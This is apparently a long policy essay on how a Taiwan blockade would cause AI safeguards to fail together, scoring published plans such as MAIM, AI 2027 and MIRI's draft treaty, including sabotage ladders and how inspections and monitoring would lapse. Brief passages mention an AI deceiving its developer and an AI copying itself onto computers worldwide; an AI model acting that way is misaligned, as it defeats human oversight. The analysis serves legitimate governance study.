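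Meanwhile, on day 18, an American AI company finds Chinese hackers in its network and cannot tell whether they copied any model weights. A week later the Commerce Department sends the leading companies a private letter, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, barring foreign nationals from their newest models. An outside evaluator with two Canadians on its team has to stop work.

On day 35 Beijing tells Chinese companies to stop publishing their models' weights. An American company had promised to take certain precautions as long as it was confident that its rivals were taking them too. It loses that confidence and drops one of the precautions. On day 40 several companies miss a deadline under the White House accord, and nobody in Washington asks them why.

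On day 60, Beijing declares that shipping companies have accepted its customs rules and withdraws most of its ships. An article in The Strategist points out that China's leaders could back away from a quarantine like this because it would not lead the Chinese public to expect Taiwan to be conquered. In both CSIS scenarios, though, a considerable Chinese presence remains around the island.

| Effect | Cause | After day 60 |
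|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue stops | The crisis directly | Resumes 17 months later, if it takes as long as defence policy talks did after 2022 |
| Fabs start fewer wafers | The crisis directly, through fuel | Power returns within days or weeks, but deliveries of chips stay low for months |
| Foreign evaluators lose access | The suspected theft | Ends when officials withdraw the letter |
| Company drops a precaution | Chinese companies' secrecy | Lasts until the company chooses to restore it |
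| Accord deadline passes | The crisis directly, through lost attention | The work probably resumes late |
| Hackers copy model weights, if they succeeded | The crisis directly, through new orders | Permanent |

From day 35 to day 60, talks, scrutiny and domestic restraint are all failing, and protection against theft may have failed too. Control over chips is weaker but still works. Two of the more serious losses, the evaluators' access and the company's precaution, were cascades rather than direct effects of the quarantine, and a separate measure could have prevented each one. An evaluator with an all-American team could have kept working, and the company could have promised to restore the precaution by a fixed date. In an invasion neither measure would help much, because the government would have its own reasons to classify the models and waive the rules.

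A luckier version is just as plausible. If Trump keeps holding back the arms package and nobody discovers any hackers, the same quarantine might do little more than delay some chips.

### The American response to Afghanistan

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last days of 1979. On 2 January 1980, President Jimmy Carter's National Security Council met for about two and a half hours. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Brzezinski 1980) lists 26 decisions from the meeting. The administration would not seek a vote on SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting nuclear missiles and bombers. It would tighten export controls, stop negotiating a general agreement on exchanges, cancel joint committee meetings on health and agriculture, suspend preparations for new consulates and reduce Soviet fishing quotas. Two days later, in *Address by President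 Carter to the Nation*, Carter also halted all licences for high-technology exports and withheld 17 million tons of grain.

The measures came together because the administration wanted to look firm. *Memorandum From Marshall Brement of the National Security Council Staff* offered "a menu of possible actions" and warned that allies would see an inadequate response as glaring weakness. A government choosing from such a menu may give up things it still values. The White House (1980) said that ratifying SALT II remained in America's interest but that considering it was "inappropriate at this time".

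Officials cut some things but let negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban continue slowly. They also kept talking about chemical and radiological weapons because they thought this served American interests.

Several of the efforts that suffered after the invasion were already in trouble. Brzezinski listed talks on the Indian Ocean, which would "remain moribund", and consular talks, which had already stopped and would not resume. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reported that even before the invasion, informal polls of undecided senators had found a serious possibility that they would reject SALT II. Ronald Reagan, then running for president, said the crisis gave Carter a convenient way to avoid that defeat.

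The treaty's limits held long after it had lost its chance of passing the Senate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) notes that both countries honoured its terms until 1986, although neither ratified it. President Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981 to please American farmers.

### The breakdown after Russia invaded Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States restricted exports of semiconductors, computers, lasers and other technology to Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (2022) names the European Union and five countries that planned similar rules. The United States also paused its regular talks with Russia on nuclear stability. On 3 March the seven other members of the Arctic Council, which handles cooperation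 in the far north, stopped taking part in its meetings. The Norwegian government's *Fellesuttalelse om Arktisk råd* (roughly, "Joint statement on the Arctic Council") announced that the seven would resume some projects without Russia.

The last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, New START, failed more slowly. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos 2023) describes how Russia refused inspections in August 2022, called off a meeting about them in November and suspended the treaty in February 2023. One of Russia's complaints was that Western flight restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases. If that was the real reason, sanctions had set off a cascade. But PISM's *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* reports that the United States had exempted inspectors' flights, and that Russia later refused to resume inspections while Washington supported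 Ukraine. So the war itself was probably the common cause, and the flights a pretext.

Here too, much had failed before the invasion. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that a high-level military dialogue was suspended in 2021 and that the two countries agreed to restore it in February 2026, within hours of New START's expiry, which left no binding limits on either arsenal.

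Some cooperation survived, for reasons that bear on AI. Russia promised to stay within New START's limits and keep announcing its missile launches, neither of which requires a meeting. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), the Pentagon opened a new hotline to the Russian defence ministry on 1 March 2022 to keep the two militaries from clashing by accident. They had used it only once by that November, according to Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*.

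The International Space Station partnership survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine because neither the United States nor Russia could run the station alone. According to Fortune (2023), the head of Russia's space programme threatened to leave after the invasion, but *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reports that Russia has agreed to stay for as long as the station operates. American and Russian crew members still fly on each other's spacecraft without charge.

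The incident channel resembles the Pentagon's line and might survive for the same reason. The AI dialogue is easier to abandon than a space station, because either government can build AI without the dialogue.

Both packages consist mainly of things that one government can withhold from another. They are good evidence that talks and technology trade break down together, but much weaker evidence about outside scrutiny, domestic restraint or theft. Neither response involved those, perhaps because the United States was not fighting in either war. Even the trade measures fit the AI case imperfectly, because tighter export controls make one of the safeguards stricter, at least on paper.

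### Failures that offset each other

Some of the harms would partly cancel out. In the earlier example of a year-long blockade, AI made only about half a year's usual progress. Suspending the rules on AI for that year would leave the world worse off only if it made each step of progress more than twice as dangerous.

In a short crisis, slower compute growth would make up for less of the lost dialogue. If the 60-day quarantine halved TSMC's output, one month's worth of chips would be lost. The world's compute would then be about 5% below trend at the end of the year, a delay of roughly three weeks, while the AI dialogue could be suspended for a year and a half.

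The delay might also come at the wrong time. An advanced chip takes around three months to make, so if the fabs kept enough power to finish the wafers already in production, most of the shortage would reach data centres after the quarantine ended. Companies would still have plenty of chips while officials were ignoring the rules, and would run short only after enforcement resumed.

Secrecy measures that keep out thieves also keep out evaluators. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the model. If a model behaves well but could help an enemy attack power grids, theft is the greater worry. Losing the evaluators could be worse if the model might escape control, because it could cause harm even with perfect security against Chinese hackers.

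An offset of this kind does more to prevent total failure than to prevent serious failure. In the earlier illustration, a crisis gave an 84% chance of losing three or more of the five safeguards. If either scrutiny or protection against theft failed in every crisis, but never both, losing all five would be impossible. The chance of losing three or more would still be 78%.

### Whether a temporary lapse would matter

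If the most dangerous step in AI development happens at an unknown moment in the next five years, the chance that it falls within any particular 60 days is about 3%. The chance is about 32% for a 19-month gap in official talks, made up of the quarantine and the 17 months after it. By this measure, the time it takes to restore a safeguard matters more than the length of the crisis.

The simple calculation may understate the danger of a short lapse. It assumes every month is equally risky, but a company that had finished a risky model might hurry to release it once the rules stopped applying, as players of Intelligence Rising did when they feared losing to a rival. If AI systems took over AI research and tripled the pace, 60 days would also bring as much progress as six months do now. Some harm is also irreversible, so restoring the rules on day 61 would not recover stolen weights or remove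 an AI system that had copied itself onto computers around the world.

However, many lapses would do no harm. Some of the cancelled talks would have produced nothing anyway, and an evaluator who returns after six weeks can still test a model before its release if the company waits. A short quarantine would matter only if AI were advancing very quickly or somebody did something irreversible while the safeguards were down.

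### What would show that the failures are nearly independent

If the failures were independent, Beijing's suspension of the AI talks would not change the odds that evaluators were about to lose access to American models. The next large drill or short quarantine could test this. If the talks stop but evaluators keep their access for the following six months, companies meet their deadlines and the Commerce Department sends no new letters, that would be evidence against a common cause, at least in mild crises. Several such cases would be needed, since one might be luck.

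The average number of failures would help too. In the illustration, about 3.5 of the five safeguards fail on average in a period with a crisis, and fewer than 0.2 in a period without one. If the failures were independent of the crisis, the average would be 0.5 in both.

Recent events offer some evidence that the safeguards fail independently. The first AI talks lapsed after May 2024, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and the Commerce Department cut off two of Anthropic's models that June. These events came months apart and had separate explanations, and no military crisis caused any of them. But the rivalry between the United States and China over AI may have contributed to all three. If so, the safeguards already share a slower-acting cause of failure, which would remain even if a war over Taiwan were avoided.

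Whether the failures would come together also depends on how officials organise decisions. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September talks left out chip export controls, which lets the two governments quarrel about chips and still discuss accidents. The failures would be less closely linked if different officials decided about AI talks, chip licences and evaluators' access, each using their own criteria. But if all three are on one list of possible responses, as arms control, trade and exchanges were in January 1980, a single meeting could end them together. The best evidence of which is more likely would be the American and Chinese contingency plans for a Taiwan crisis, which neither government has published.

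## Published plans that rely on an American lead or on deterrence

Unlike the two governments, many people who plan for the arrival of superintelligence publish their plans. Some of these plans depend on the United States staying ahead of China. Others depend on each country being able to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects.

### A scale for judging the plans

| Score | What the text contains |
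|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of a crisis over Taiwan or between great powers |
| 1 | A mention, without an account of what the crisis would do to the plan |
| 2 | An account of how a crisis would threaten one safeguard |
| 3 | An analysis of how a crisis would affect several safeguards together |

Scoring a plan means searching it for "Taiwan", "TSMC", "blockade" and "war", then reading the passages around each result, because "war" often appears only in comparisons with the Cold War, which score no points.

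Planners may have considered the danger even if their plan scores low. They may have discussed it privately, covered it in another document or decided they had nothing useful to add. A high-scoring plan may still be fragile, since a plan would get a 3 for explaining exactly how a blockade would make it fail.

### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for an American lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. He doubts that a treaty to slow AI development would last, because a country could gain that advantage by cheating for a few months.

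His plan for safety depends on an American-led alliance getting about two years ahead. The alliance could then pause for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its compute from improving AI to making it safe. Once China saw that it had lost, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

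This plan needs chips and, even more, protection against theft. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that without much better security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The plan also needs enough domestic restraint that someone uses the lead to work on safety instead of extending it. Talks with Beijing matter mainly at the end.

He does see the danger over Taiwan. He points out that forecasts of AGI around 2027 coincide with the date by which China wants to be ready to invade, and asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. He sees "a real chance" that the last stage of the race will take place during a world war, and ends the chapter with "Then all bets are off." His treatment of the danger scores a 1. Elsewhere in the series he suggests relying on allies such as Japan and South Korea for new fabs, but mainly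 because building them in the United States has been slow and expensive.

A blockade would probably shrink the American lead in compute, but the lead in model quality is a bigger problem because it is already so short that a six-month pause might use it up even without a crisis. A blockade would also make the final deal much harder to reach, since Beijing would have little reason to believe a promise of noninterference from a country that was helping Taiwan resist.

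Depending on a lead could even make the crisis more likely. According to an article in Lawfare, Beijing might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to achieve unification and remove the American lead in AI at the same time, although political considerations would probably matter most.

### The scenario AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story, and it states that it is not a recommendation. But one of its two endings shows a route to safety much like Aschenbrenner's. The leading American company finds signs that its best AI is deceiving it, brings in outside experts and uses part of its lead to build a safer one. The government helps by giving the company its American competitors' chips.

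In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its best company is six months behind. Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to neutralise the American advantage in chips. The story gets a 1 because it presents an attack on Taiwan as an option but does not explore how one would affect the safer ending.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* starts from estimates that the leading American company had nearly nine times as much compute as its Chinese rival in May 2025, then considers the destruction of Taiwan at two dates in 2026. In the comments on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a reader asks the AI 2027 forecasters to allow for the possibility that China catches up in compute because the United States has lost its supply from Taiwan. Neither country would then have "a lead to burn" if its AI turned out to be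 misaligned, and such a lead is the main thing that makes the forecast's safer ending possible. The US government could still pool the chips already in American data centres, but pausing to build a safer model might let China overtake.

*AI 2027* has carried a note since November 2025 explaining that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that later dates make the omission more serious. If superintelligence were coming in 2027, an unrelated war would have had little time to start first, but some of the forecasters have since moved their median dates to the 2030s. According to the essay, their overall forecasts did not mention a possible conflict, which would score 0. It also mentions another scenario in which China does not blockade Taiwan until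 2034, and then only because of American cyberattacks on Chinese AI.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that trying to win the race to superintelligence outright is too dangerous. They expect that China would not let an American project to build superintelligence go ahead unopposed. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the United States lost control of the superintelligence, and the United States could dominate China if it kept control. China would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

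They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threat is against the AI project itself, at least to begin with. It applies to a project that aims at dominance, or that lets AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster than people can follow. Ordinary commercial AI is supposed to be safe from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

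| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages; breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run so that the model disappoints; making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres; threatening things unrelated to AI |

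The threat deters because a government has little reason to start a project that it expects to lose before completion. Data centres are also hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in. According to the paper, physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because hacking would be enough.

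The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until missiles are on their way, but under MAIM a government has to act before its rival's AI project succeeds. It must therefore judge what the rival is building and how close it is to finishing.

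Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the two countries to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections, reporting whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. The two countries could also share an off-switch for dangerous projects. Ideally, the standoff would end with both countries supervising a slow and careful attempt at superintelligence.

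MAIM depends heavily on communication between Washington and Beijing. It doesn't require American companies to keep out Chinese spies, which the paper describes as implausible and even harmful. A double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send their talent abroad. If a crisis led companies to disconnect their networks, spies would have less to report and MAIM would be less stable.

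### Why its authors want chip factories outside Taiwan

MAIM could stop a sudden bid for superintelligence, but it would not determine which country had more chips for its economy and armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend increasingly on how many chips a country has, and they call the West's reliance on Taiwan a critical vulnerability. They note that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade.

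They also think China would suffer less from the loss of Taiwan's chips. By their account, China's annual spending on its own chip industry matches the entire budget of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. They warn that a blockade or invasion "may spell the end of the West's advantage in AI" and could leave China as the only great power. They propose that Western governments pay for advanced fabs at home.

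*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) raises a different concern about Taiwan. It warns that a national project using the existing supply chain, including chips made and packaged in Taiwan, might build Chinese spying devices into its own data centres. It says that moving production to the United States would take years, "time we may not have".

*Superintelligence Strategy* scores 2, the highest of the plans considered here, because it explains how a crisis would threaten the chip supply. But it discusses Taiwan in a chapter on competitiveness and discusses sabotage in a separate chapter on deterrence, and it doesn't consider how a war over Taiwan would affect the deterrent.

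### Whether sabotage could stay limited in a war

A blockade would strengthen the threat to attack data centres, because they would be as easy to attack as before and nobody could replace the chips. The accompanying promise, that a country which holds back will keep its data centres, would be harder to preserve. In a war over Taiwan, each side would have other reasons to attack them, as Iran did when it struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

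Some invented numbers show why this matters. Let G be what a government would gain from a bid for superintelligence that survived, and H the value of an ordinary AI programme that survived. Suppose that in peacetime a rival would wreck the bid with a probability of 80%, but would wreck the ordinary programme with a probability of only 5%. The bid is worth making only if

0.2 × G > 0.95 × H

so G would have to be almost five times H. Now suppose that war raises the two probabilities to 90% and 70%. The condition becomes

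0.1 × G > 0.3 × H

and G only has to be more than three times H. Attacks have become more likely in both cases, yet the deterrent is weaker because holding back no longer buys much safety. War would probably also increase G, since a superweapon is worth more to a country that is already fighting.

Some of MAIM's methods could cause confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But they also recommend cyberattacks that leave few signs, and point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. A government that cannot prove sabotage may let the matter drop in peacetime, but during a blockade it might blame the enemy for an ordinary fault, or mistake a warning about one AI project for the start of an attack on computers its armed forces were using.

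In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold raises the related objection that MAIM requires governments to see each other's progress more reliably than they can. A crisis would make that progress even harder to see, because inspectors would leave and companies would look harder for spies.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly reply that they are describing an existing situation, not advocating attacks. They compare themselves to the analysts who studied nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. They also think the alternatives are worse. In their view, a voluntary pause would fail because neither side could check on the other, and a race for monopoly would provoke the attacks that MAIM is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later titled a reply to critics *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

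These are reasonable answers to the charge of warmongering, but they do not show that the ladder would still work during a war that had begun for another reason. Spying and covert sabotage would probably continue without causing much escalation, because both sides would expect them. But a missile strike on a data centre in mainland China or the United States would be very hard to keep separate from the rest of the war.

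### Preparing to stop a Chinese project

American analysts now discuss such strikes openly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers what the United States and China might each do as the other approaches AGI. Stokes wants the United States to deny China its technology, open diplomatic channels that cover AGI, and develop better ways to track progress towards it. He also recommends an exercise to explore when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. If China reaches AGI first, he thinks the United States should be ready to copy or steal the technology.

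Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Yam News (2026) reports that at an event in September he included Chinese data centres among the possible targets for physical strikes, but accepted that attacking them could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea extremely reckless because it would mean striking sites for what they might do.

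The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, responded that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. According to Yam News, he wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the region and against targets in the United States itself. He said his aim was to deter an attack. Hu does not speak for the government, but his reaction is a reason not to assume that Beijing would see a strike on a data centre as a limited act.

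The case for taking such risks depends on how much AGI would be worth. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* goes further and argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to defeat a great power easily. If leaders agreed, they would have little reason to start a war over AGI. But MAIM would also be a weaker deterrent, because a government that did not fear its rival's AGI would not risk much to stop it.

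The summary of CNAS's report warns that the race for AGI could increase the risk of military conflict, but doesn't name Taiwan. The warning earns the report at least a 1. After a blockade, denying China new chips would matter less, and the diplomatic channels would probably be closed. The exercise the report recommends would still be useful, especially if one version began with a quarantine of Taiwan.

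### What the AI companies have published

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a framework for managing the risks of their own models. Each company tests its new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and adds protections as those abilities grow. This approach requires domestic restraint and protection against theft, as well as outside scrutiny if the results are to be checked.

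A model's capabilities trigger the protections in these frameworks, so a blockade would not trigger any of them. The frameworks have no provisions for a war or a year without new chips, so they score 0. The closest provisions are the clauses about competitors, which cover the case where rivals take fewer precautions.

Most of the testing could continue during a blockade, because the company would still have its staff, methods and existing chips. But the government might decide who saw the results, and customers and the armed forces would compete with the safety team for compute. A company could prepare for that competition by promising its safety team a fixed share of whatever compute it had.

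Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued for a plan closer to Aschenbrenner's, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in AI and negotiates from strength. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that Amodei told an audience in Davos that letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China would be "a big mistake", and discusses this alongside the American industry's dependence on TSMC. Keeping chips from China helps preserve the American lead, but a blockade of Taiwan would threaten the larger chip supply that the lead depends on.

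| Plan | Score | Safeguards it needs most | What would remain after a long blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 1 | Control over chips; protection against theft | A smaller lead, perhaps too small to spend on safety |
| *AI 2027*, safer ending | 1 | Control over chips; outside scrutiny; domestic restraint | Pooled American chips, but less time to use them carefully |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 2 | Talks; control over chips | The means of sabotage, with less reason for either side to hold back |
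| *Superpowers and AGI* | At least 1 | Talks; control over chips | Exercises and intelligence work |
| Company frameworks | 0 | Domestic restraint; outside scrutiny; protection against theft | Tests, if the government allows them and compute is available |

### Why planners leave a war out

A story about the future has to choose one path. *AI 2027* calls itself "one of many possible futures" and compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go. Even if a blockade before 2030 has a 40% chance, as Metaculus users estimated, a path without one is still more likely. A war in the story would also make it harder to see what AI was expected to do by itself.

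The *AI 2027* team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and at least one reader wrote about a war. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, the destruction of TSMC limits compute for about five years, while the United States and China race to build new factories, which will take more than four years. A member of the *AI 2027* team praised a scenario with a similar chip shortage but thought it ended too soon, and asked what would happen in 2028 and 2029. The criticism is fair, because a shortage postpones the difficult decisions about superintelligence, and a useful scenario has to show who makes them when chips are available again.

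*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that forecasters may leave out shocks from outside AI, provided they say so and ideally estimate how likely the shocks are. Leaving them out is harder to justify in a plan than in a forecast. A forecaster who leaves out a war may still be right about the most likely future, but a government following a plan has to act even if a war breaks out.

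Planning for war may also be a job for other specialists. An AI company knows little about coast guards or gas tankers, so its guesses about them would be of little use. Stokes has co-written a separate CNAS report on how other countries would respond to a crisis over Taiwan. Dividing the work this way is sensible as long as somebody brings the two subjects together. An AI planner could leave the naval questions to specialists and still say what to do if no new chips arrived for a year and the Chinese government stopped answering calls.

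## Published plans that rely on agreement or a halt

Other planners want the United States and China to limit AI together instead of racing or threatening sabotage. Their plans need far more cooperation than the two governments' few official talks have produced, so a crisis over Taiwan would strain these plans more than those based on racing or sabotage. The same four-point scale applies.

### What the two governments would have to agree

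Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes the least demanding proposal. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its own society harder to hurt. Mazarr puts the most weight on this last measure, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending data centres. The plan has no inspectors, so each government would rely on its own intelligence agencies.

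Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no country faces a single moment when it must attack or lose. This argument is less convincing if AI systems take over AI research and progress suddenly speeds up. He accepts that leaders might still attack if they mistakenly believed such a moment had come. His essay discusses preventive war over AI but not Taiwan, and scores 1.

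The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wants far more. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Countries would later use it for a halt that could last decades. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt, medium if governments leave companies largely alone, and high under either an American national project or mutual threats of sabotage. These ratings concern wars related to AI, so the paper scores at least a 1.

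MIRI turned the idea into treaty text in November 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, still uses that text. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would also ban research that makes training much cheaper. It would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared site under continuous inspection. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto.

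The draft, which scores 1, deals with Taiwan mainly as the source of most AI chips. It suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. It acknowledges the island's "delicate geopolitical situation" and the danger that AI could trigger wars, but has no provision for a war that begins for other reasons.

ControlAI, a campaign group, had proposed a similar plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The plan would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years and create an international commission, a shared laboratory and a tribunal.

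*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends slowing progress towards superintelligence rather than halting it completely. Its "Plan A" would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that the two countries would take joint control of new chips, track down existing ones and move almost all of them into data centres that the other side could audit. AI would keep improving up to a limit that both countries raised together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted people.

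AI Futures Project expects 98.5% of existing chips to be found. It thinks a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive, and puts its chance of success at less than 10%. One reader objected that China might sign anyway, just to slow the United States.

Plan A scores at least 1. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that its planners see about a 48% chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or roughly 6% a year. But he criticizes them for treating Taiwan as a peripheral complication.

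Even 48% may be too low. The Metaculus forecasts (40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035) imply that if there is no blockade before 2030, there is a 50% chance of one in the following five years. Other forecasters think a blockade is much less likely, and the deal might reduce the risk, but a blockade alone could account for most of the 48%.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy extends MAIM and draws on earlier proposals for centralised international control of AI. It warns that a state facing permanent domination might decide that crippling its rival's AI projects was the safest option left. This warning earns the plan at least a 1, although this too would be a war over AI. The plan also shares MAIM's problem that sabotage is hard to keep limited once a war has begun.

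China's proposals would require less. In July 2025, China suggested a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai and published an action plan that stressed common standards and help for poorer countries. Neither would stop anyone from training a model. The organisation might keep meeting during a blockade, but largely because it would not require either side to open its data centres.

### Leaving an agreement

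Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country may withdraw if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Agreement" threaten its supreme interests. A blockade of Taiwan might not qualify, because the agreement's subject matter is AI. The country must also give 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable.

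No government at war would do that. It would be more likely to stop complying without formally leaving, as Russia did when it suspended New START. The draft agreement has no rules for suspension. War does not automatically end a treaty between the countries fighting, according to draft articles the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2011. So the agreement could remain in force while the two governments disagreed about which parts still applied.

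The draft mentions stronger ways to deter withdrawal. Each country could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chips, or every chip could need regular approval from both countries to keep working. Plan A relies on a similar threat. According to Friedman, it would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them if the deal broke down.

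A deal that destroys chips when it fails is safer than one that leaves them available for a race. But neither side could easily replace the chips during a blockade. American commanders who depended on a site in Mongolia, which borders China, would expect to lose it in the first days of a war. Friedman warns that such hostage sites could encourage a country to strike first, seize them or destroy them in a false alarm. A kill switch has the same drawback, since it could shut down an enemy's hospitals and banks along with its AI training.

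### MIRI's draft during a 90-day blockade

Suppose MIRI's draft has been in force for two years when China blockades Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. The rules below come from the draft, but the events are invented.

On day 1, Taiwan expels the Chinese inspectors from its fabs. The draft requires any factory that nobody can monitor to stop making AI chips, so TSMC should stop while it still has electricity. Taiwan refuses, and China accuses it of breaking the rules first.

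On day 3, an American hospital group wants to train a medium-sized model. The run is below the banned size but large enough to need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the Chinese inspector withholds approval. Lawful training of this size soon stops in both countries, which is a good way for the system to fail in terms of safety.

The same need for consent, however, can block inspections. On day 8, American satellites see lorries leaving a declared Chinese data centre for an army base. China has 36 hours to acknowledge an American query and five days to answer it. It says the lorries were carrying generators. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The inspection needs the approval of both council members, and China refuses.

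By day 25, sanctions have disrupted the inspectors' flights and pay, and each government suspects the other's inspectors of choosing targets, so the inspectors go home. The draft then requires both countries to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. Neither country does, because banks, hospitals and the armed forces depend on those chips.

The agreement's director-general lowers the training limit on day 1 as a precaution. Emergency changes expire after 30 days unless the council approves them, and it doesn't approve this one, so the old limit returns on day 31. By day 90, both countries have missed the deadline for updating their chip registers.

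| Way of checking | What it needs | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No permission from the other side | Show where large sites are and whether they are running |
| Spies and informants | Access to people inside | Still useful, but much more dangerous for the informants |
| Cameras and power meters on site | Maintenance and a data link | Blind wherever the owner has cut the link |
| Resident inspectors | Visas, flights and safety | Gone |
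| Challenge inspections | Consent from both governments | Blocked since the second week |
| Tracking of new chips | Inspectors in the factories | Stopped in Taiwan |

The remaining monitoring would not reveal a banned training run. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A declared site with 100,000 of them could reach it in less than three hours, so neither country would have to hide any chips. Satellites would show a busy data centre, as they had before the blockade, but not whether it was training a new model or running an old one.

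Some barriers to cheating would remain after inspectors left. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables in peacetime. A government that wanted to cheat would first have to rewire the building. Monitoring devices inside the chips might also keep working, but according to the draft, good ones would take an estimated two to five years to develop, and owners could probably bypass today's versions.

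### Whether an agreement could prevent the war

Defenders of these plans could reply that an agreement would make the crisis less likely. It would remove one reason for war, the fear that a rival is about to gain overwhelming power through AI. It would also give each government something to lose by fighting, and regular contact with the other. If war came anyway, each side would still want the other not to build superintelligence, and keeping its own promise would be the simplest way to preserve that restraint.

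Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft, compares it to a defensive military coalition and notes that former enemies have formed such coalitions against an urgent common threat. Britain and the Soviet Union did so in July 1941, three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. RAND's game-theory model of mutual sabotage gives this some support, because including the accumulating danger of misused or uncontrollable AI in the model could create conditions for cooperation.

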